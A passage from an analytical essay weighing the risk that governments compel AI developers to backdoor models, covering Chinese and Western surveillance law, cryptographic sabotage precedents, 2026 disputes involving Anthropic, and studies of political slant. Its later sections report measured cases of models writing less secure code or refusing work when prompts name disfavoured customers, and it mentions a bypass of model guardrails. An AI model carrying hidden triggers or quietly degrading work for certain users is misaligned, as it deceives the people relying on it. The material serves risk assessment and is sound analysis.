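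Huawei also cited a review of Zhong Lun's opinion, written by the London firm Clifford Chance. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the review carries a disclaimer saying it should not be taken as a legal opinion on Chinese law. It also reports that Zhong Lun's managing partner is a deputy Party secretary. That is a reason to doubt the firm's independence, but it doesn't show that the firm misread the statutes.

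Donald Clarke, who taught Chinese law at George Washington University, thinks the argument over wording largely misses the point. Reynolds reports in *US Legal Expert* that Clarke regards Chinese courts as "an arm of the state" rather than a check on its power. Huawei answered with another commissioned opinion, according to which a company could sue the government for forcing it to install spyware. The opinion cited a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from administrative acts.

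The directory is weak evidence, because suing a local bureau over a permit is very different from suing the Ministry of State Security over a secret order. According to Han's *China extends global legal reach*, the American lawyer Dan Harris told a congressional commission that Chinese courts rule fairly 90% of the time, but he made an exception for critical cases. A lawsuit over an order to sabotage foreign customers would surely be a critical case. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes in *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) that the Communist Party uses law "to wield power, not constrain it".

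Specialists don't all share this view of the courts. In *The Chinese Legal System in U.S. Courts*, Clarke (2023) describes a case in which an American software firm sued the Chinese government for copyright infringement. Jacques deLisle, another law professor, testified that the firm could get a fair trial against it in China. The American judge believed him and dismissed Clarke's contrary testimony as "speculative". Clarke calls deLisle's position, "to put it mildly", a minority one among scholars of Chinese law.

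Companies also have reasons to obey the government that never come up in court. In the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, Clarke mentions Jack Ma, who disappeared from view for several months after he criticised financial regulation. Ma co-founded Alibaba, which now publishes Qwen. If one of the richest men in China could not count on the law to protect him, a team of engineers in Hangzhou has little reason to expect its protection.

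Clarke's argument supports premise 1, but it makes the National Intelligence Law much less important than its critics suppose. If the state can compel companies whatever the statutes contain, it could do so before the law passed in 2017 and could still do so if the legislature repealed Article 7. Carlsson similarly writes that the law confirms an existing practice, and that power and custom make refusing difficult. Yang recalls that the journalist Shi Tao received a ten-year sentence in 2005 after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his emails. That was twelve years before the intelligence law, and the company was American. Documented cases of compelled help usually involve handing over records, as this one did.

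The law may also apply to developers based outside China. Carlsson reads it as covering Chinese citizens abroad, the Chinese branches of foreign companies and, probably, the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warns that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work in China for American firms to help its intelligence services. An American developer with a research office in Beijing would therefore have some of the same exposure, and a buyer couldn't tell this from its publisher domicile. Clarke notes that ByteDance is a Cayman Islands company and that operating in China exposes it to government pressure, "but that's not the same as having legal jurisdiction." For a buyer worried about backdoors, the relevant concern is pressure, which depends on where a company has people and assets.

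### Rules that openly shape a model's answers

The Chinese state already uses public rules to make developers change how their models behave. In July 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim measures on generative AI with six other agencies. The measures require adherence to "core socialist values" and ban content such as pornography, false information and incitement to subversion or separatism. Developers must get their training data from lawful sources and, if inspectors ask, explain where the data came from and how their algorithms work.

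A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should test their models before applying. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 questions drawn from it must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. It must refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question.

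China has since added more rules. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and a national standard based on the 2024 document took effect that November. The Cybersecurity Law's 2025 amendments added an article committing the state to support AI research and monitor AI's risks more closely. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled customised AI agents ahead of new rules on human-like AI, according to a July 2026 item in China Law & Practice's *Dispute Resolution* (2026). In October the same journal reported that a regulator had fined technology companies over the identification of AI-generated content.

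These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. Publishing weights on a foreign platform does not by itself make a developer subject to the rules, and a Canadian bank that downloads the weights for its own staff in Toronto has no obligations to the Chinese regulator. An American company that offered a chatbot to the Chinese public would have to comply.

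Chinese legal requirements still affect the weights released abroad, because nearly every leading Chinese developer also serves users in China, and training one model for both markets costs less than training two. Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release". A developer could remove some of it from the copy it publishes abroad, but Chinese law gives it no reason to do so.

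This censorship differs in kind from sabotage. The content rules are public and apply to every competitor, and outsiders can test models for their effects. A sabotage order would go to a particular company and would be useless once the target learned of it. The regulator's examiners judge a model by its answers and take no part in training it, so an agency that wanted a hidden trigger would need cooperation from the engineers who prepare the data or train the model.

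The content rules do provide some support for premise 1, though. They show that the state can get developers to shape a model's weights for political reasons. They have also created regular contact between officials and the people who build the models, so anyone in the security services who wanted to make a discreet request would know whom to contact.

The state can also decide whether a model leaves China. Webster writes that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". China Law & Practice reported in October 2026 that China planned to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, including AI, on national security grounds. If officials applied those limits to published weights, each release might need their approval. That would give them a chance to ask for changes, although so far they have mostly let releases continue.

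### From the power to its use

Premise 1 is probably true. No Chinese statute clearly authorises an order to plant a backdoor, and one appears to forbid it, but a developer that received such an order could not challenge it in an independent court. The same reasoning would apply to any state with a powerful security service and obedient courts.

How much this should worry a buyer depends on what the state does with the power. The prior probability of a compelled backdoor in a particular model is the product of three probabilities:

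P(state can compel it) × P(state orders it, if it can) × P(developer delivers a working backdoor, if ordered)

The years of argument over Article 7 concern the first of these factors, which makes the least difference to the prior. Suppose, with invented figures, that the last two multiply to 2%. A reader convinced by Tanner and Clarke might set the first at 100%, which gives a prior of 2%. A reader who finds more protection in the statutes than even Daum does might set it at 70%, which gives 1.4%. Both priors are above the buyer's break-even point of 0.5% in the earlier example, so both readers would reject an unaudited model. If the last two factors multiply to 0.02% instead, both readers would accept it.

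The statutes don't show how often, if ever, Beijing has ordered AI developers to cooperate. The House committee that investigated Huawei and ZTE in 2012 concluded that Chinese law would oblige them to cooperate with a malicious request, but it did not find that any breach had occurred. As of 2019, according to Byford, the United States had still not presented evidence of coordinated hacking by Huawei. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law also requires anyone who receives an order to keep it secret.

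## Secret and compelled access in the United States and allied countries

Premise 4 is that developers outside China are materially less exposed to secret government demands. American and allied agencies have tampered with commercial technology for decades, and leaks and court files have revealed several of these operations.

### Products that Western agencies rigged

Governments that wanted cipher machines without ties to either Cold War bloc often bought them from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, met the American cryptographer William Friedman, and the meeting reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States control over the devices, according to the National Security Archive (2020). According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND,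 secretly agreed in 1970 to run the company together. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes, and the company sold to some 120 countries (Daily Sabah, 2020), including Iran, India and Pakistan. German, Swiss and American journalists exposed the operation in February 2020 with the help of a classified CIA history. Miller (2020), in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, reported that the CIA had read the messages of allies as well as adversaries.

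The company's Swiss registration misled its customers. But the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected it of ties to the West. This suspicion protected them, though it was about who controlled the company rather than where it was registered.

In the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, the weakness was in a public standard. Encryption keys come from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the traffic. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, published this random-number generator with the support of the National Security Agency (NSA). It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It takes its output from the point sQ (Q added to itself s times) and its next secret number from sP. Nobody can feasibly work back from sQ to s. But whoever chose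 the points could have picked them so that P = dQ, where d is a number only they know. In that case

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

so a single output gives away the next secret number and every output after it. The standard drops 16 bits of each output, which only means that the attacker has to try about 65,000 candidates.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by the US agency NIST, could contain a back door. In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption standards, and NIST advised against using the generator. That December Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in a toolkit that other companies built into their products. RSA denied knowingly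 weakening its products.

Juniper Networks, an American maker of firewalls, used Dual_EC with its own choice of Q. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. An intruder had replaced Q with a different point in 2012, which would let whoever chose the new point decrypt customers' private connections. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had included Dual_EC at the Pentagon's insistence, and that Juniper's investigators blamed the intrusion on Chinese hackers. If so, a weakness that the American government wanted in the product ended up helping a rival government, at the expense of customers who had bought from an American company.

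Some operations don't involve the manufacturer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA newsletter that described how agency staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance implants and sent the boxes on to the customers. A photograph showed them opening a Cisco carton, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. People who download an AI model have a defence that those customers lacked, because they can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer publishes.

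The FBI even ran a supplier of encrypted phones. In 2018, after the FBI shut down a company that sold such phones to criminals, an informant offered it a successor called ANOM. The phones attached a hidden key to every message and sent a copy to a server for the police. About 12,000 phones reached criminal groups in more than 100 countries. The FBI and its partners announced the operation in June 2021, with some 800 arrests. ANOM's customers were almost all suspected criminals, so the case is weak evidence about products sold to the general public.

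In these operations, the agencies bought one company, paid another, recruited an informant and opened other people's parcels, none of which needed a statute like China's National Intelligence Law. Premise 4 usually rests on a comparison of laws, which leaves out all of these methods.

### A suspicion that weakened

Dual_EC also made people suspicious of other standards the NSA had helped develop, including a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. The NSA had supplied a starting number, or "seed", for each curve without explaining where the seeds came from. Critics worried that it had tried enormous numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it understood. The usual story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

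In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) offered a more mundane explanation for the seeds, "It's just timestamps". Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Someone had started an ordinary random-number generator from a computer's clock and tried its outputs in order. For the curve called P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

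This leaves too few possible seeds for a backdoor. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to find seeds that produce a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed roughly a billion trillion possible seeds (about 70 bits of freedom). Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion (barely 30 bits). The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the rest are missing, but his calculation allows for this.

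Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that suspicion of the curves was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in Dual_EC. The agency's record justified examining the curves, but not assuming the worst about them. Examination settled the matter because the seeds came from a short procedure that anyone could run to reproduce them. Outsiders can't check Kimi K3 or most American models this way because they don't have the training data.

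### What officials can order

The main American surveillance power over foreigners is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and broadened in 2024. It allows the government to target non-Americans abroad and to make American communications providers help. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not each target. A provider can challenge a directive to help, but the proceedings are usually secret. Yahoo challenged one under an earlier law and lost in 2008, after the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. The government did not release the main case files until 2014.

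Section 702 concerns access to communications, so it would be a strange basis for ordering a developer to alter published weights. But American officials have obtained engineering help in secret. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had written a program in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for something US intelligence had specified. Yahoo called the report misleading.

In 2016, the FBI and Apple disputed whether a court could order a company to write new software. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. A magistrate judge relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789, to order Apple to build a version of its operating system that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing itself. Apple refused in an open letter. A judge in New York rejected a similar request. The Justice Department dropped the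 San Bernardino case after someone else unlocked the phone, and no higher court decided the question.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, ministers can issue a "technical capability notice" that requires a communications company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. The company must not reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice covering encrypted cloud backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering the strongest encryption for these backups to new British users and challenged the notice before a tribunal, which refused the government's request to keep the existence of the case secret. American officials announced in August that Britain had backed down. In October the Financial Times reported a second notice, limited to British users.

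Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers anyone who develops software for use with an online service, which could include an AI developer. Officials can require a company to build a new capability, and the tasks they may assign include concealing covert work. The text of the Act comes closer to authorising a hidden change to a product than any Chinese statute does. However, officials may not demand a "systemic weakness". A backdoor in published weights would probably break that rule because it would reach everyone who downloads them, but a change to a hosted model that affected only one suspect's account might not.

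| | What officials can order | Secrecy | Court review | Refusal in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Help with surveillance of foreigners; power to order new software is unsettled | Usual in intelligence cases | Independent courts, often in secret | Apple in 2016 |
| Britain | An ability to remove encryption | Companies may not reveal notices | A judicial commissioner approves notices; a tribunal hears challenges | Apple withdrew a feature and went to the tribunal |
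| Australia | New capabilities, but no systemic weakness | Disclosure can mean prison | No judge's approval beforehand; limited review afterwards | No prominent case |
| China | "Necessary support" for intelligence work, which the law leaves undefined | Recipients must keep orders secret | No independent court | No known case |

China differs fairly little from the other three in what officials can order and in secrecy, but much more in the last two columns. Apple could publish its objections, hire lawyers and expect a judge to listen, whereas a Chinese developer that received a demand from the Ministry of State Security could do none of this safely. An order to sabotage a product is therefore harder to enforce in the United States and more likely to leak. But the Yahoo cases are a reason for caution, because the public hears about a refusal only when the company is free to talk.

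### American AI developers and their government in 2026

In 2026, two disputes involving Anthropic tested how much control the American government has over its AI companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the one over exports. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The reported reason was that someone had found a way past the safety guardrails, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

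Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Some businesses lost access in the middle of a task. A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. Legal commentators called the restrictions the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

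Withdrawing a product is very different from corrupting it, and this order became public within days. But the order shows how quickly an American developer may change what foreign customers receive after a letter from the government. It would have affected an open-weight model much less, because Anthropic could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded.

The other dispute had begun months earlier, when Anthropic refused to let the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a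 supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in March. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

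In August Judge Rita Lin set aside a designation the department had made under one procurement law. The department's original case relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. By the time she ruled, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press, and Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech.

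On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applies a 2018 statute that defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. By two votes to one, the judges held that the statute requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the department's concern that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch, but the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber".

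The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the statute for people who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association's analysis, agrees with her and calls the ruling a "troubling precedent" for contractors. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. That seems a fair reason to choose another supplier, but a weak reason to treat a company that states its restrictions openly as a possible saboteur. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive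 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

The case is not evidence of backdoors in American models. The department feared that a developer would refuse to help the state, which is the opposite of what critics of Chinese developers fear. But the majority's reasoning doesn't depend on nationality, because any developer can change how a model behaves when it trains the next version. Users of a downloaded model avoid this risk until they want to upgrade.

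The dispute also shows that refusing the government publicly can hurt a company. Anthropic was able to defy the government, sue it and win in one court, which is hard to imagine in China, but it lost its contracts with the department. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. An American company that received a secret request for help would have this example in mind.

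### What the precedents prove

The precedents show that a product from a democracy can be secretly compromised. They don't show that American and Chinese models are equally likely to contain a backdoor, though people who cite Crypto AG in this debate often write as if they did. Most of the precedents date from before 2016, and companies have resisted more openly since the Snowden leaks. The agencies involved were also trying to read communications. Rigging a cipher machine for that purpose shows that an agency will deceive customers, but not that it would make a power company's software fail.

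Counting known cases can't show which country has tampered more, because secrets get out more easily in some countries than in others. If each operation of this kind in China had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that ten operations had all stayed secret (0.95¹⁰). The American list is long partly because the press could publish Snowden's documents and courts unsealed Yahoo's case. China may therefore have tampered more or less than the United States, even though its list of exposed operations is shorter.

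In the earlier formula for the prior, independent courts lower the chance that the American state can compel a developer, and the risk of a leak or a lawsuit probably lowers the chance that the developer delivers. Given what the NSA did with Dual_EC, there is no comparable reason to think the state is unlikely to give the order when the targets are foreign. The formula also leaves out the RSA route, in which an agency pays for what it wants and so needs no power to compel.

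For a buyer in the American government, premise 4 holds up well, mainly because the United States has little reason to sabotage its own agencies. Courts matter less here than whom a backdoor would target. A British or Australian ministry can make a similar argument with somewhat less confidence, since the CIA read allies' messages too.

### A buyer to whom both powers are foreign

The argument is different for countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. Section 702 allows the US government to collect the communications of non-Americans abroad, so the government can target a Brazilian ministry under it but not an American one. China could target the Brazilian ministry too. Brazilians have no vote in either country, and neither government owes the ministry an explanation. American courts still help the ministry indirectly, by making it easier for developers to resist demands for access and for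 journalists to find out what happened.

The effect on the decision can be large. In the earlier invented example, the priors were 2% for maker A and 0.2% for maker B, and origin decided the choice between unaudited models if a backdoor would cost between $50 million and $500 million. If a third-country buyer thinks B's government is also a plausible adversary and raises B's prior to 1%, B is acceptable only below $100 million. Origin then matters only between $50 million and $100 million, and above that range the buyer should accept neither model without an audit.

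Third countries can sensibly consider a developer's country and still reach different conclusions about the same model. Taiwan has an obvious reason to fear China more than the United States. Pakistan, which bought Crypto AG's rigged machines and has close military ties to China, could reasonably fear the United States more. The answer depends on how the developer's government regards the buyer, so a US rule can't settle the question for Pakistan.

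A third country also has to think about losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries could build their own frontier AI, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining guaranteed access to American models, domestic control over the machines that run AI, and open-weight models as a hedge.

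A buyer outside the United States and China may have to weigh opposite risks. A government the buyer can't influence could cut off access to a hosted American model, while a downloaded Chinese model stays available but might contain something its developer hid. Using one model from each country helps only if the buyer arranges them well. If the prior probabilities of a backdoor are 2% for one model and 1% for the other, and the risks are independent, the chance that both have backdoors is 0.02%, but the chance that at least one does is almost 3%. A ministry that has each model check the other's work, and lets neither act alone, gets closer to the smaller figure. A ministry that gives the Chinese model to the tax office and the American one to the border police is exposed to a backdoor in either.

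## Measured differences between Chinese and American models

Laws and old espionage cases indicate what governments might do to a model, but testers have also measured what released models do, mostly by asking them political questions or having them write software for different customers. The results are relevant to premise 5, that Chinese models are alike enough to treat together. Some politicians also cite the results as evidence of sabotage, but that use is harder to justify.

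### Political answers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that accept images as well as text. Seven were from Chinese developers, including four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.2 and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, so only one was American. The researchers showed the models 200 images related to sensitive subjects, such as Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked in Chinese and in English what each image showed. In other runs, they reduced famous photographs to outlines, or named a person or event without showing an image. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, graded all 21,708 answers. An answer counted as state-aligned framing if it promoted the Chinese government's account, as when a model described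 a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade".

By Claude's grades, 12.89% of the Chinese models' answers had state-aligned framing, against 3.98% for the other two models. The language of the prompt made about as much difference as the developer's country:

| Developer and prompt language | State-aligned framing | Refusal | Missing or wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer, Chinese prompt | 18.7% | 4.1% | 84.0% |
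| Chinese developer, English prompt | 7.1% | 5.2% | 82.8% |
| Other developer, Chinese prompt | 6.4% | 1.0% | 92.0% |
| Other developer, English prompt | 1.6% | 3.6% | 86.5% |

A Chinese model asked in English did about as well as a non-Chinese model asked in Chinese. The researchers fitted an equation in which the influences add up:

log-odds of framing = α + γ × (Chinese prompt) + δ × (Chinese developer) + effect of the task

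Prompting in Chinese multiplied the odds of a slanted answer (the chance of a slanted answer divided by the chance of an unslanted one) by 3.67, and the factor was nearly the same wherever the model came from. The non-Chinese models were less slanted but did worse on facts, mostly because they left out things the researchers thought a good answer should mention.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the grader. By Claude's grades, Chinese models were 3.2 times as likely as American models to slant an answer. By GPT-5.5's grades, they were 1.6 times as likely, and grades from three human experts on a sample of 200 answers gave the same ratio. The smaller figure therefore seems more reliable, although the experts often disagreed about what counted as slant. Both AI graders missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts marked as slanted, so the true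 rates are probably higher than those in the table.

Even the existence of the gap is less certain than 21,708 answers would suggest, because they came from only nine models. When Yang and colleagues compared models rather than individual answers and corrected for the number of tests they had run, the difference was not statistically significant. On Chinese prompts, all seven Chinese models scored above both of the others. That would happen one time in 36 if origin made no difference, but four of the seven are versions of Qwen and so are hardly independent.

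The gap between the Chinese models and the others was wider on sensitive images, which is the stronger sign that origin matters. On images whose subjects have a record of censorship, the Chinese models slanted 18.38% of answers and the others 5.92%. On less sensitive images, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the figures were 3.54% and 0.37%. A general difference in skill should have produced a more even gap. This result, too, is weaker when GPT-5.5 grades the answers. The extra gap on sensitive images is then half as large and not statistically significant.

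The Chinese models also vary widely. From oldest to newest, the four versions of Qwen gave slanted answers 4.8%, 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0% of the time. The oldest is barely above the non-Chinese average, and the three Chinese models from other developers average about 8%. Refusals fell from 9.0% in the oldest Qwen to 4.6% in the newest, so a tester who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become less censored. A keyword search for refusals caught fewer than 5% of the slanted answers. The versions differ in size and design, so Alibaba may not have changed its policy. All nine models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and a model the size of Kimi K3 could behave differently.

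Tests of text models found similar differences. In a February 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models. Anoni.net's summary, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), reports that the Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes. Every model refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and other models was larger than the difference between languages. This result is less favourable to origin-blind testing than the one for images, perhaps because Pan and Xu measured refusals and errors rather than slant. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another AI model judged that Qwen had censored 98 of its 113 answers on sensitive topics.

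CAISI found an especially wide gap between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. When tested in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, similar to the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The share was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A publisher building a news chatbot for Chinese speakers therefore has good reason to worry, but a Mexican insurer using the model to summarise claims has very little.

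### European assessments and American steering

Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on topics beyond China's domestic taboos, according to an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). DeepSeek's answer to a question about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha mentioned international concern in vague terms and added, without prompting, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue." The service concluded that the model hides key information about Estonia's security. Its examples are striking, but they don't show how often DeepSeek gives such answers, and they include no American model's answers to the same questions.

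The nonprofit Policy Genome compared six models from different countries on only seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's talking points. Beijing's content rules don't obviously explain why this happened only in Russian. The Russian-language text DeepSeek was trained on is a more likely cause, and American developers train on such text too.

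Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded a broader study of models from ten companies, some of them Chinese originals and others foreign products built on them. The researchers found traces of what they call "Chinese information guidance" in models from all ten, in languages that included Japanese, Malay and Hindi. They also prompted models to reveal their reasoning, and Qwen produced an instruction to keep answers "positive and constructive" about China but "neutral and objective" about the United States. This is weaker evidence than the answers themselves, because a model can generate plausible instructions that nobody gave it, but the difference fits what the other studies measured.

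American developers also steer their models. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. For a time, Grok's answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Uren concludes that imposing an ideology on a model produces unexpected results, and that Grok's flattery of Musk should make people doubt its other answers wherever Musk has an interest.

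Musk's preferences shape one company's product, while China's content rules apply to every developer that serves the public there, which is why similar gaps turn up in Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. But the benchmarks described above test only for the Chinese government's preferred accounts. A model whose answers favored its American owner, or the US government's position on a disputed war, could get a perfect score on all of them. The benchmarks therefore support the conclusion that Chinese models are more slanted about China, but not the broader conclusion that American models are more honest.

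### Code for customers Beijing dislikes

Slanted answers about Tibet matter little to a bank that wants help with its software, unless political training also affects the code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) was the first prominent evidence that it might. The company tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, with and without irrelevant details about the customer. Without those details, 19% of the code had serious flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

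CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions of the customer and collected up to 250 answers for each. If the answers were independent, one or two of the 120 descriptions would look as bad as the Tibetan control system by chance. Uren suspected that the company had picked out its most egregious result. But CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and chance is a less likely explanation for that broader pattern. When the prompt didn't describe the customer, DeepSeek's code was nearly as secure as that of a Western open-weight model, which had flaws 16% of the time.

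*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, tried to replicate the result and found no noticeable difference between two of the politically sensitive descriptions and a control. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The test used about 100 answers per description, too few to detect an eight-point gap reliably, and the grading marked 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a sensitive description, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. CrowdStrike had also left out details needed to reproduce its work exactly.

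### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, published a wider comparison in 2026. *What's in America's Code?* covers four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The firm made 3,389 test runs, using eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer, but scored only 1,016 of those runs for flaws, a shortfall it attributes to refusals.

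Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more flaws when the customer was the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, 130%, according to Luria. Flaws also increased for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, by 20% for one and 5% for the other. Booz Allen describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as flat so, by elimination, the 18% decrease on its chart is Claude's.

If Booz Allen spread the scored runs evenly, each model had about 200, divided among all those tasks and customers. A 5% increase is then probably noise, though a 130% increase is much harder to dismiss. Refusals could also distort the comparison. A model that declines difficult tasks for one customer but attempts them for another will seem to write worse code for the second, even if it treats every task it accepts the same way.

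One American model is also too few to represent American models. If three of the five models had got worse for reasons unrelated to origin, Claude would still have had a 40% chance of being one of the two that didn't. Claude is also a closed, premium product, and Booz Allen tested no American open-weight model alongside it. The choice of American model can reverse a comparison. In CAISI's late-2025 results on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of the problems, compared with 63.0% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 and 42.6% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Booz Allen avoids part of this problem by measuring how much each model changes from its own baseline, but a weaker model may also be easier to distract with irrelevant details.

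The chart also uses a flawed baseline, comparing code for a US federal agency with code for no named customer. Booz Allen ran prompts that named a Chinese government agency, and those would make a better control. If Qwen3-Coder writes equally bad code for Chinese agencies, the lower quality is tied to government work in general rather than to American customers.

Part of the study replaced the short descriptions with longer personas, which differ in more than nationality. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer with no further background. The American one works on classified systems, undergoes rigorous security review and must meet named US defence standards. These references to security ought to make the code safer, so they could hide a bias against Americans. They could equally lead a model to write a longer, more elaborate program with more places for mistakes. Booz Allen also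 matched its Chinese persona, a telecoms engineer, with an American one in the same industry. Comparing those two would be fairer.

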